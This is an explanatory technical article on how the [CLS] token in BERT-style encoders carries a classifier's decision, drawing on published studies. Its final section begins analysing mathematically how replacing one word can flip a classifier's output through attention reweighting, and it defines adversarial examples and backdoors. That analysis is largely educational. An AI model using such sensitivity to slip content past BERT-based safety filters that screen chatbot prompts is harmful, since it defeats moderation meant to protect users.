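# The [CLS] token in BERT-style classifiers: how it carries the decision, how it is attacked and how it is explained

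## What is the [CLS] token, and how does a classifier decide from it?

BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It is an encoder, which means it turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each piece of the text. To build a classifier, engineers add a small network that turns the encoder's output into a label, such as a sentiment, a topic, or a verdict on whether a comment breaks a site's rules. This network usually uses only the vector for [CLS] (short for "classification"), a special token that the software adds to the start of every input and that doesn't represent any word in the text.

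*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. The figures below are for BERT-base.

### From a review to a [CLS] vector

Take the review "The film was not dull." A tokeniser first cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Common words stay whole, while a rarer one such as "unwatchable" may come out as "un", "##watch" and "##able", with the double hash marking a continuation. Here the five words and the full stop give six pieces. The tokeniser then puts [CLS] in front and a separator, [SEP], behind:

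```
[CLS]  the  film  was  not  dull  .  [SEP]
```

If the task concerns two texts, say a question and a candidate answer, both go into one sequence with a [SEP] after each.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including special ones, and any text beyond that has no influence on the decision unless the software feeds it in some other way. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) found in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* that 12.69% of the film reviews in IMDb, a standard sentiment dataset, exceed the limit. Keeping the first 128 and last 382 tokens of a long review gave them a test error of 5.42%, compared with 5.63% for keeping only the first 510.

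Each token now becomes a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token's identity, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text. All three are the same for [CLS] in every input, so its vector starts out identical for a positive and a negative review. Any information the vector later holds about the film must come from the other positions, inside the encoder layers.

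Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update [CLS], an attention head (one of twelve that run side by side, each with its own matrices) takes the dot product of the [CLS] query with the key of every position and divides by the square root of the key's length, which is 64. It then applies softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

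```
α_j    = exp(q_CLS · k_j / √64) / Σ_i exp(q_CLS · k_i / √64)
output = Σ_j α_j v_j
```

The share α_j is the attention weight that [CLS] gives to position j. Each head's output for [CLS] is an average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares. If one head gives 0.5 to "not", 0.3 to "dull", and spreads the remaining 0.2 over the other six positions, including [CLS] itself, its output is 0.5 times the value vector of "not", plus 0.3 times that of "dull", plus small contributions from the other six. Another matrix combines the outputs of the twelve heads into one vector of 768 numbers.

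The layer adds this result to the vector that [CLS] already had, instead of overwriting it; this is the residual connection, and it lets earlier information survive. Layer normalisation follows: subtract the mean of the 768 numbers, divide by their standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Next comes a feed-forward network, which expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, passes them through a smooth non-linear function and compresses them back to 768. A second residual connection and a second normalisation finish the layer. With h for the vectors at all positions, the whole of it is:

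```
a     = LayerNorm(h + Attention(h))
h_new = LayerNorm(a + FeedForward(a))
```

The feed-forward network and the normalisation work on each position separately, so a word can affect [CLS] only through attention. The same computation runs at all eight positions at once, and then eleven more layers repeat it, each with its own weights.

When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on the output of different layers, the error on IMDb fell from 11.07% with the first layer to 5.42% with the last. Classifiers normally use the last layer, and "the [CLS] vector" without further qualification means the token's hidden state in that layer, h_CLS.

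### From the [CLS] vector to a decision

The classification head is tiny next to the encoder. In the common implementation it computes

```
logits = W_cls · tanh(W_pool · h_CLS + b_pool) + b_cls
```

The inner part is called the "pooler", a misleading name because it doesn't combine the tokens' hidden states. In the source code of PaddleNLP, an open-source language library, the pooler takes the hidden state of the first token, drops the others, and applies a linear layer and then tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The *BERT* documentation for Hugging Face's library, the most widely used for such models, describes the same steps. W_cls has one row per class, so it produces one score, called a logit, for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit.

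Devlin and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and many others write the head more simply, as softmax(W·h). The softmax converts logits into probabilities without changing their order, so it doesn't affect which class is chosen. Leaving out the pooler makes a modest difference. The surface that separates two classes in the space of [CLS] vectors is flat without the pooler but curved with it, and the pooler's tanh limits how much any one coordinate of the pooled vector can add to a score.

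A toy example with vectors of two numbers instead of 768 shows how a decision flips. The pooler only applies tanh, and the biases are zero. The row of W_cls for "positive" is (2, −1), and the row for "negative" is (−1, 1).

| | h_CLS | after tanh | "positive" logit | "negative" logit | positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.29, 0.10) | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
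| One word changed | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.10, 0.29) | −0.09 | 0.19 | −0.28 |

The logit margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. The classifier labels the original review "positive" with a margin of 0.67. After the edit, the margin for "positive" is −0.28, so the output changes to "negative". The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero. In this example, those are the points where three times the first pooled number equals twice the second.

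With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). The original review therefore gets "positive" with a probability of about 66%, and the edited one with about 43%. For confident predictions, the margin is a better measure of how far the prediction is from flipping, because the probabilities bunch up near 100%. A probability of 99% corresponds to a margin of 4.6, and 99.9% to a margin of 6.9.

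### Why the first position, and why it works

Devlin and colleagues introduced [CLS] for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from unlabelled text. They used two pre-training tasks. In masked language modelling, the training software selects 15% of the tokens and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals. This trains the vectors at word positions but does not directly teach the model how two sentences relate, which matters for tasks such as question answering. The team therefore added next-sentence prediction. In half the examples, the second segment of the input followed the first in the source text, and in the rest it came from elsewhere in the corpus. The model had to predict which case it was from the final [CLS] vector, and BERT did so with 97 to 98% accuracy.

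The evidence suggests that [CLS] becomes a summary through fine-tuning rather than next-sentence prediction. Fine-tuning is the second stage, in which training continues on labelled examples of one task, and Devlin and colleagues warned that the vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before then. Fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of the encoder along with the head. For a two-class task, W_cls has only 1,536 weights, against 110 million in the encoder, so most of the capacity to adapt is in the encoder. Each labelled example changes the attention matrices a little, so that more of the evidence for the right label ends up at the first position. The resulting summary is specific to the task, so a sentiment classifier's [CLS] vector doesn't need to preserve who directed the film.

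Experiments that remove next-sentence prediction support this, though they disagree about whether removing it lowers accuracy on some other tasks. Devlin and colleagues found that without it, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9% on QNLI, a task of matching questions with sentences that answer them, but only from 92.7% to 92.6% on SST-2, which is film-review sentiment. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated the comparison and found no general harm. Their best format without the task scored 92.7% on SST-2, against 92.9% with it, and 84.7% against 84.0% on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows logically from another. They speculate that the earlier experiment may have removed the training objective but still used pairs of segments as input, which would have handicapped the model. In both experiments, the task made almost no difference for sentiment, and a classifier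 could learn to decide from the first position without it.

The design requires attention in both directions. In BERT, every position can attend to every other, so [CLS] can draw on the last word of the review as easily as on the first. In a left-to-right model such as GPT, each token attends only to itself and the tokens to its left. A token at the start could attend only to itself, so its vector would be the same for every text. Only the last position has access to the whole input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's guide to fast decision models, explains that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, commonly start from a left-to-right model and therefore use the last token's hidden state where BERT would use [CLS].

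In a bidirectional encoder, a summary token at the end of the sequence could do the same job as one at the front. Putting the token at the front is convenient because its position doesn't depend on the text's length.

Restricting the model to leftward attention also lowers its accuracy. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version on the same data, again without next-sentence prediction. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.5%. On SST-2 it fell only from 92.6% to 92.1%, presumably because a few words are often enough to show whether a short review is positive or negative.

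### RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT

Later encoders kept the [CLS] design and changed much of what surrounds it.

| Encoder | Pre-training task | Reach of attention from [CLS] | Input to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | Masked words and next-sentence prediction | Whole input, every layer | [CLS] vector |
| RoBERTa (2019) | Masked words | Whole input, every layer | [CLS] vector |
| DeBERTa (2020) | Masked words; replaced words in version 3 | Whole input, every layer | [CLS] vector |
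| ModernBERT (2024) | Masked words | Whole input in every third layer, a 128-token window in the rest | [CLS] vector by default, or the mean of all token vectors |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and differs mostly in having a better training recipe. It trains on over 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16, uses larger batches, and chooses new words to mask each time a text is repeated. It also drops next-sentence prediction, which leaves no pre-training task to train a pooler, so fine-tuning has to learn that part of the classification head from scratch.

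DeBERTa computes attention scores differently from BERT. BERT combines a word's identity and position before the first layer, and the two remain mixed in later layers. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps separate vectors for content and relative position, and computes each attention score as the sum of content-to-content, content-to-position and position-to-content terms. This lets the model directly give "not" more weight when it is next to "dull". Absolute positions enter only near the end, where the model predicts masked words. Version 3 replaced that prediction task. As Roitman explains, a small generator swaps in plausible substitutes, and the encoder learns to classify each token as original or replaced.

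ModernBERT differs most from the description above. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained it on 2 trillion tokens with 30% of words masked, moved layer normalisation before each attention and feed-forward block, and raised the maximum input to 8,192 tokens. To reduce the computation for such long inputs, they made only every third layer global, meaning that it attends to the whole text. In the other layers, [CLS] can attend only to the opening words because it is the first token, so information from the last paragraph of a long contract has to reach it through the global layers.

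Hugging Face's *ModernBERT* documentation notes this limit beside the setting that switches the head from [CLS] to mean pooling, which averages all token vectors (the next section compares the two). One sentiment classifier on Hugging Face, fine-tuned from ModernBERT-base, uses mean pooling. So one has to check a classifier's configuration to know whether it decides from [CLS], because the encoder's name isn't enough to establish this.

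### Where encoder classifiers are in use

Chatbots have not displaced BERT-style classifiers, mainly because chatbots take more computation. A classifier needs one pass through a fairly small network, while a generative model produces its answer token by token. Roitman estimates that a BERT-style decision takes 5 to 50 milliseconds and a typical call to a large generative model takes half a second to five seconds, but cautions that these figures vary greatly with hardware and input length.

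Warner and colleagues reported in December 2024 that encoders remained common in search and classification, and that many pipelines still ran on the original BERT. Some encoders work alongside large language models, flagging toxic prompts before a chatbot answers or routing a query to the right tool. Roitman's 2026 guide describes the same uses and adds detail on search, where a "cross-encoder" takes a query and a document as one input and computes a relevance score from the [CLS] vector. Walmart's search engine runs BERT-based models of this type at scale. DeBERTa is also widely used as the base for reward models. Roitman's guide is one practitioner's overview, drafted with the help of language models, so it is better evidence of how encoders are used than of how common each use is.

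When a classifier controls access to something users want, people have a reason to attack it, and its operators have a reason to ask why it made a decision. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier err, in a way meant to keep the true label the same. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attribution is a score for how much each input token contributed to a decision. For the review above, it would measure how much of the margin came from "not" and how much from "dull".

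## How do the words of a text reach the [CLS] vector, and what does it hold?

Information about a word can reach [CLS] only through attention, either directly from the word's position or by way of another position.

### Direct and indirect routes

In layer 1, [CLS] attends to the raw embeddings of "The film was not dull." Its vector can then record that the text contains "not" and "dull", and their positions, but the embedding of "dull" is still the same as in "The film was very dull." In the same layer, the position of "dull" attends to its neighbours, and its vector can change to reflect the "not" before it. In layer 2, [CLS] can therefore receive information closer to "not dull" from that one position. By layer 12, [CLS] is averaging vectors that have already passed through eleven layers.

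After each of the first eleven layers, information that started at "not" can be at any of the eight positions. That gives 8^11, or about 8.6 billion, possible routes to [CLS] in layer 12, even without distinguishing the twelve heads in each layer. Most of these routes presumably carry almost no information. Only routes that end at [CLS] can affect the decision, because the vectors that layer 12 computes for the words are not used in it.

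Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much mixing goes on in BERT-base before any fine-tuning. For the vector e_j at position j in some layer, they defined the contribution of input token i, with embedding x_i, as

```
c_ij = ‖∂e_j / ∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j / ∂x_k‖
```

The derivative in the numerator measures how far the vector at position j moves when the embedding of token i changes a little. Dividing by the sum over all tokens turns the contributions into shares that add up to 1. On 408 sentence pairs from MRPC, the paraphrase dataset, a token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Nearby tokens contributed more than distant ones after every layer, but the share from distant tokens grew in the later layers.

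When [CLS] attends to the position of "dull" in a late layer, most of what it receives depends on other words. But in the last two layers, a position's own token was still the largest single contributor to its vector about 70% of the time. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to embeddings, and for 93% of tokens, the nearest embedding in the same input was the right one.

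An experiment with swapped words shows the indirect route. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained small classifiers, called probes, on a frozen model's vectors to find out what information the vectors contain. One of their probes had to detect whether two adjacent words in a sentence had been swapped, and another had to tell whether the main verb was in the present or the past tense. They ran each probe on the [CLS] vector and on the mean of the other token vectors, layer by layer. Guessing would get 50% right on either task.

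| Layer | Swapped words, from [CLS] | Swapped words, from the mean | Tense, from [CLS] | Tense, from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 57% | 82% | 87% |
| 2 | 55% | 72% | 85% | 88% |
| 3 | 65% | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| 4 | 73% | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| 6 | 82% | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| 8 | 84% | 91% | 89% | 89% |
| 9 | 87% | 91% | 89% | 89% |
| 12 | 87% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Mohebbi and colleagues published the accuracy of the mean and its lead over [CLS]. The [CLS] columns show that accuracy minus the lead, and they may be off by a point because both figures were rounded.

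Tense usually shows in a single verb, so [CLS] can pick it up directly in layer 1. Detecting a swap requires comparing neighbouring words, but [CLS] in layer 1 can draw only on raw embeddings, so the probe does no better than guessing. A probe on the mean vector reaches 84% by layer 3, while one on [CLS] doesn't get there until layer 8. A gradient analysis by the same team found most of the evidence at the swapped words themselves. This is consistent with the word vectors changing first and [CLS] picking up the change later. Negation in the film review should behave similarly, since it also depends on two words together, although none of these probes tested it.

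### What the attention heads do before fine-tuning

Particular attention heads do some of this mixing between neighbours. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in pre-trained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half of their attention to the previous token. Five others, all in the first six layers, gave more than half to the next token. Other heads tracked grammatical relations over longer distances. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance.

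A surprising amount of attention went to tokens with little or no meaning. Heads in the early layers often attended to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the deep layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] received over half of all attention. It occurs twice in each passage, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to [SEP] is a way for a head to do nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when nothing relevant is present. In the head that links objects to verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues doubt another possible explanation, that [SEP] gathers a summary of its segment, which [CLS] then collects. At the [SEP] positions, heads gave over 90% of their attention to the two [SEP] tokens, so a summary could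 draw on little of the text. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to [SEP] also made almost no difference to the model's output.

The early attention to [CLS] also contributes little to the summary, because when "dull" attends to [CLS], information flows from [CLS] to "dull". In the first layers, [CLS] has little information about the text to pass on. Classification depends instead on the attention that [CLS] gives to other positions.

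Clark and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely [CLS] spreads that attention. Entropy is higher the more evenly a head divides its weight. In most layers, [CLS] spread its attention about as widely as other tokens did. In the last layer, its average entropy was 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even split among about 49 tokens. At least before fine-tuning, [CLS] therefore seems to draw broadly on the whole passage in the last layer rather than on a few decisive words.

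### Why the pre-trained vector depends on the sentence boundary

Brunner and colleagues also applied their gradient measure to [CLS] and found that it differed from ordinary tokens. The largest contributions came from the tokens immediately before and after the first [SEP], which separates the two sentences, rather than from the opening words next to [CLS]. The second sentence appeared to contribute more than the first.

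Next-sentence prediction is a plausible cause, since it trained the model to predict from [CLS] whether the second segment really followed the first. The words where the two segments meet are good evidence for this. For example, if the second segment opens with "he" or "however", the words just before it should supply a person or a claim for it to refer to. Training therefore rewarded a [CLS] vector that was sensitive to such clues, but not one that recorded whether a film was dull.

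Brunner and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They measured only BERT, so they could not compare it with a model trained without next-sentence prediction, such as RoBERTa, which would be a natural test. Punctuation could also contribute, since the token before [SEP] is usually a full stop, and full stops attract a lot of attention in deep layers anyway.

If the hypothesis is right, the pre-trained vector is specialised for a task that few people need. A single film review has no boundary in the middle, and its only [SEP] comes at the end, so fine-tuning has to change what information [CLS] collects.

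### What fine-tuning changes

*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a visual tool for comparing the attention behind a [CLS] vector before and after fine-tuning. The tool starts at [CLS] in the last layer and finds every position to which at least one head gives an attention weight above a chosen threshold. It then repeats the search from each of those positions, moving back one layer at a time until it reaches the first. The resulting map shows the strongest routes by which words could have reached the decision.

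On paraphrase detection, the pre-trained [CLS] tended to favour phrases that the two sentences shared, such as "triple crown" and "funny cide" (a horse's name) in a pair about horse racing. After fine-tuning, it favoured words that differed between the sentences, which are more useful for showing that one does not paraphrase the other. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning shifted attention from nouns towards verbs and prepositions, which express how the nouns are related.

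In an example from QNLI, the task of matching questions with answers, information from the question can reach [CLS] through the answer. The question asks what percentage of some farmland grows wheat, and the candidate answer begins "More than 50%". In the fine-tuned model, [CLS] attended to this answer phrase. One layer earlier, the phrase had attended to "what", which in turn led back to the rest of the question. The phrase could therefore already carry information about the question when [CLS] attended to it.

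These are selected examples, and DeRose and colleagues don't count how often each pattern occurs. The examples also rely on attention weights, whose value as explanations is disputed (discussed in a later section). They make it plausible that fine-tuning redirects [CLS] towards evidence for the task, but don't show how general this change is.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) compared attention weights before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks, averaging over many inputs. The last two layers changed the most on every task except detecting duplicate questions on Quora.

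Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found much the same in the vectors themselves. They computed the similarity between every pair of vectors for 5,000 tokens, before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A high correlation means that tokens with similar vectors before fine-tuning still have similar vectors after it. Fine-tuning on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, mainly changed the top layers, while training the model to parse grammar changed layers from about the fifth upwards. Even the top layers keep a good deal of their old structure, since *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports correlations above 0.5 for them. These results are averages over many tokens, and the [CLS] vector may well change more because it is the only one the classification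 head uses.

The linguistic information from pre-training largely survives fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the F1 score of a probe for parts of speech fell from 97.53 to 97.36, and the score of a probe that identifies expressions referring to the same thing fell from 95.72 to 95.23. Merchant and colleagues conclude that the information remains available even where the classifier doesn't use it. They also found that fine-tuning changed the vectors much less for text unlike the training data. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may therefore produce a less adapted [CLS] vector for a complaint about a bank than for a film review.

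This division of labour fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the first layer alone is enough to classify most IMDb reviews correctly, presumably because individual words often show whether a review is positive or negative.

Kovaleva and colleagues report that BERT scores 49.1% on SST-2, the film-review sentiment task, without fine-tuning and 92% with it. The low score is probably due to the untrained classification head, which would score near chance whatever vector it received. The score is therefore not evidence that the pre-trained [CLS] vector contains nothing about sentiment. A probe trained on the frozen vector scored 87% on swapped words.

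The same experiment includes a more informative comparison, between random and pre-trained starting weights. Kovaleva and colleagues got 80.5% on SST-2 and 61.0% on MNLI when they fine-tuned from random weights, and 92% and 78.6% when they fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. Labelled examples alone can teach a network to bring a fair amount of sentiment information to [CLS], and pre-training adds much of what it needs for MNLI, the harder task.

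### How much of the vector the decision uses

The [CLS] vector has 768 numbers, but a two-class decision needs far less. Without the pooler, the logit margin between classes A and B is

```
margin = (w_A − w_B) · h_CLS + (b_A − b_B)
```

where w_A and w_B are the two rows of W_cls. Only one direction in the space matters, the direction of w_A − w_B. If the vector moves in any of the 767 directions perpendicular to it, the margin stays exactly the same. With k classes, at most k − 1 directions matter. The pooler's tanh makes the relationship less simple, because the direction that changes the margin then varies from one input to another.

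This result is about directions, which can combine all 768 coordinates. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, asked whether a single coordinate could be enough to classify a text. They focused on outlier dimensions, which they define as coordinates whose variance across texts is at least five times the average. They fine-tuned eight language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on five two-class tasks and repeated each run with four random seeds. Then they replaced the classification head with a threshold on one coordinate.

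To set the threshold, they took 500 training sentences, found the coordinate ρ with the highest variance and computed its mean μ. The rule is

```
label = 0 if x_ρ ≤ μ + ε, otherwise 1
```

Here x_ρ is the value of that coordinate for the sentence to be classified. The program tried every ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, reversed the inequality if that worked better, and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the training data. The team then measured that version's accuracy on validation data and repeated the procedure for every other coordinate.

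| Task | BERT, full model | BERT, highest-variance coordinate | BERT, best coordinate | RoBERTa, full model | RoBERTa, highest-variance coordinate | RoBERTa, best coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.86% | 77.58% | 91.37% | 94.35% | 63.85% | 93.26% |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 90.11% | 69.69% | 89.66% | 92.78% | 59.69% | 91.84% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 90.13% | 68.27% | 87.59% | 90.99% | 81.53% | 89.14% |
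| MRPC (paraphrase) | 84.80% | 76.04% | 80.69% | 86.15% | 80.70% | 84.38% |
| RTE (entailment) | 61.01% | 55.60% | 61.73% | 76.56% | 70.31% | 79.69% |

The highest-variance coordinate is a poor substitute for the full model in BERT and RoBERTa. Its MRPC score is even worse than it looks, because always choosing the more common answer would score 68.38%. But another coordinate usually comes close to the full model, as BERT's fifth-ranked coordinate by variance does on QNLI. The best-coordinate scores are probably slightly inflated because each is the highest of hundreds, which may be why a single coordinate appears to beat the full model on RTE. Choosing the highest score could hardly account for 89.66% on QNLI, though.

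Rudman and colleagues found that coordinates with higher variance generally gave higher accuracy, which follows partly from arithmetic. If two classes are equally common and their means on a coordinate differ by d, the variance of that coordinate is the variance within the classes plus d²/4, so moving the classes apart raises it. Consistent with this, BERT had 2 outlier dimensions before fine-tuning and 62 different ones across the tasks and seeds afterwards, and the average variance of the largest rose from 0.10 to 4.87. Variance also depends on other things, such as how common the tokens are, so the coordinate with the most variance may not be the one that separates the classes best.

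Rudman and colleagues don't say how they obtained the "sentence embedding" that these results describe. For BERT and RoBERTa, it is most likely the [CLS] vector or something computed from it, since that is what the standard classification head uses. The study also includes left-to-right models such as GPT-2, where the embedding must come from somewhere other than the first position.

The results mean that one coordinate would be enough for classification, not that the classifier relies on only one. Fine-tuning appears to encode the same answer in many coordinates, and the head can combine all of them. For a two-class task, then, much of the last-layer vector repeats the model's decision, so calling it a summary of the text is an overstatement.

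### [CLS] against mean pooling

Before fine-tuning, averaging the vectors at all positions usually works better than using [CLS] alone, as might be expected if the evidence is spread across the text. In the experiments by Mohebbi and colleagues, the mean matched or beat [CLS] in nearly every layer on four of the five probing tasks. In the last layer, it led by 2 points on detecting swapped words, 5 on whether the object of the sentence was singular or plural, and 19 on sentence length, and it tied on tense. On the fifth task, detecting whether two clauses joined by a word such as "and" had changed places, [CLS] led from layer 8 onwards by up to 4 points. Perhaps this is because clause order is a property of the whole sentence, and [CLS] already collects information from every position.

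Fine-tuning should narrow the gap, because training can bring the information the task needs into whichever vector the head uses. The evidence for this is more indirect and comes from a review of earlier work in *MaxPoolBERT* (Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling, 2025). *MaxPoolBERT* cites a 2020 experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which classifying from other token positions made only a minor difference to accuracy. It also reports that the last-layer vectors at different positions are very similar to each other, and that the choice of pooling method matters less after fine-tuning. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer either method after fine-tuning. A later section covers exposure to backdoors, which is a separate consideration.

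MaxPoolBERT itself tests whether the standard [CLS] vector leaves useful information behind. Behrendt and colleagues tried three changes to BERT-base:

- Take the [CLS] vectors of the last three layers and keep the largest value of each coordinate.
- Add an extra attention layer with four heads, in which the last-layer [CLS] attends to all positions once more.
- Do both, taking the coordinate-wise maximum over the last three layers at every position and then applying the extra attention layer. They call this version MaxPoolBERT.

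Each version was trained three times on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The average score was 79.63 for ordinary BERT, 80.02 with the maximum over [CLS] vectors, 80.70 with the extra attention layer and 80.88 for MaxPoolBERT. Most of the gain therefore came from letting [CLS] attend to the words again, while earlier versions of the [CLS] vector added little.

| Task | Training examples | BERT | MaxPoolBERT | Difference |
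|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 634 | 49.77 | 55.40 | +5.63 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 63.42 | 66.06 | +2.64 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 82.43 | 85.95 | +3.52 |
| STS-B | 5,750 | 88.47 | 88.22 | −0.25 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 53.59 | 55.35 | +1.76 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.55 | 92.74 | +0.19 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 90.96 | 90.73 | −0.23 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 90.65 | 90.65 | 0.00 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.27 | 83.82 | −0.45 |

The scores are accuracies, except for CoLA and STS-B, which use correlation measures. Behrendt and colleagues' results show MaxPoolBERT beating the baseline on at most six of the nine tasks, not the seven they claim. The count reaches six only if QQP is included because of a slightly higher F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall.

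The average gain comes entirely from four small datasets, WNLI, RTE, MRPC and CoLA, and the other five tasks together show a slight loss. WNLI alone provides over a third of the gain, and ordinary BERT did no better than chance on it. Three runs per task are also few for such unstable training. The baseline's standard deviation between runs was about 5.9 points on WNLI and 6.3 on CoLA, which is larger than the improvement on either. The gains on MRPC and RTE are more credible because they are somewhat larger than the spread between runs.

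Fine-tuning alone seems to move nearly all the useful information into the [CLS] vector when there are tens of thousands of labelled examples, but with only a few thousand it may leave some in the vectors at the word positions, where an extra attention layer can still collect it.

### A special summary or a convenient place to read?

The [CLS] token can summarize a text only if it can attend to it. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested a new, trainable [CLS] token placed before the text in Llama-3.2-3B, a left-to-right model of the GPT type. Classifying from that token gave F1 scores of 0.000 and 0.301 on two datasets, while mean pooling gave 0.851 and 0.864. In a left-to-right model, a token placed first cannot attend to the text after it. This explains the low scores more simply than limited training of the new token, the cause the paper gives, and it means that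 more training would not help.

In BERT, [CLS] is mainly a convenient position for a classifier to read. Two-way attention gives it access to the whole text, but every other position has the same access, and without fine-tuning, mean pooling often extracts more information. Pre-training does make the [CLS] vector different from the others, apparently because of next-sentence prediction, but this difference is of limited use to a sentiment classifier. Fine-tuning turns the vector into a summary of the text because the classification head reads only that position.

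The last-layer vector at "not" may still identify the word, but the classification head receives only the [CLS] vector. If an edit elsewhere in the review changes the information that reaches [CLS], the classifier can give the wrong answer even though the evidence for the right one is still present in the encoder.

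## Why can a change at any position shift the [CLS] vector?

Softmax never makes an attention weight exactly zero, so replacing any word within the 512-token limit changes the output of an attention head at [CLS], if only slightly. The new word adds its value vector to the weighted average and changes the attention weights on all the other words.

### Two effects on one attention head

Consider a head in layer 1, and let s_j be the score of position j before softmax, q_CLS · k_j / √64. Someone replaces the token at position j. The [CLS] embedding is the same for every input, so its query stays the same, and only the key and the value at position j change. If the new key raises the score by δ (or lowers it, when δ is negative), the weight of position j becomes

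```
α_j' = α_j e^δ / (1 − α_j + α_j e^δ)
```

The attention weights must still add up to 1, so when position j gains weight, the other positions lose the same total, each in proportion to the weight it had. If a new word replaces "dull" and draws more attention, "film" and "not" get less, even though those words did not change.

Let r be the average of the other value vectors, weighted by attention. Before the edit, the head's output was α_j v_j + (1 − α_j) r. Afterwards it is α_j' v_j' + (1 − α_j') r. Subtracting one from the other gives

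```
change in output = α_j (v_j' − v_j) + (α_j' − α_j)(v_j' − r)
```

The part with v_j' − v_j is the value effect, the change that would occur if the new word had the old word's attention weight. The part with α_j' − α_j is the reweighting effect, which is large when the new word receives much more attention than the old one and its value vector is unlike the average of the other words' value vectors.

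### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has one layer and one head, and each token's value is a single number, the margin the text would have if that token got all the attention. Each of n tokens has value +0.5 and attention is uniform, so the margin is 0.5. An edit then replaces one token with another whose value is −3.

| Tokens | Rise in score | New token's weight | Value effect | Reweighting effect | New margin |
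|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.050 | −0.175 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.514 | −0.175 | −1.624 | −1.299 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.005 | −0.0175 | 0 | 0.4825 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.092 | −0.0175 | −0.303 | 0.179 |

With 20 tokens and unchanged weights, the margin falls to 0.325 and the decision holds. If the new token also scores 3 higher than the old one, its weight is e³/(e³ + 19), or 0.514. The margin drops to about −1.30 and the decision flips. Reweighting causes 90% of that drop. In a text of 200 tokens, the same token and score give a weight of 0.092, and the decision holds with a margin of about 0.18.

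The margin here is 0.5 − 3.5α_j', so the decision flips once the new token has more than a seventh of the attention. For this, the score has to rise by more than ln((n − 1)/6), which is 1.15 for 20 tokens, 3.50 for 200 and 4.44 for 510, about the most that BERT accepts. Longer texts make the decision harder to flip, but the required rise grows only with the logarithm of the length, because softmax is exponential in the score.

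The starting margin also matters. If each token had the value 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same replacement would flip the decision on the 20-token text without any rise in score, because the margin would fall from 0.1 to −0.055.

A real BERT layer has twelve heads, and some of them may give the new token little weight. The residual connection also keeps the old [CLS] vector and adds the heads' output to it. The numbers illustrate how a flip can happen but don't measure how often it does.

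### From one head to the input gradient

The analysis so far covers a head in layer 1, where only position j has changed. By layer 2, every position has attended to the new token and moved a little, including [CLS], whose query is therefore different too. For a small change, the effect on a head's output at [CLS] in any layer is

```
d(output) = Σ_i α_i dv_i + Σ_i α_i (v_i − output) ds_i
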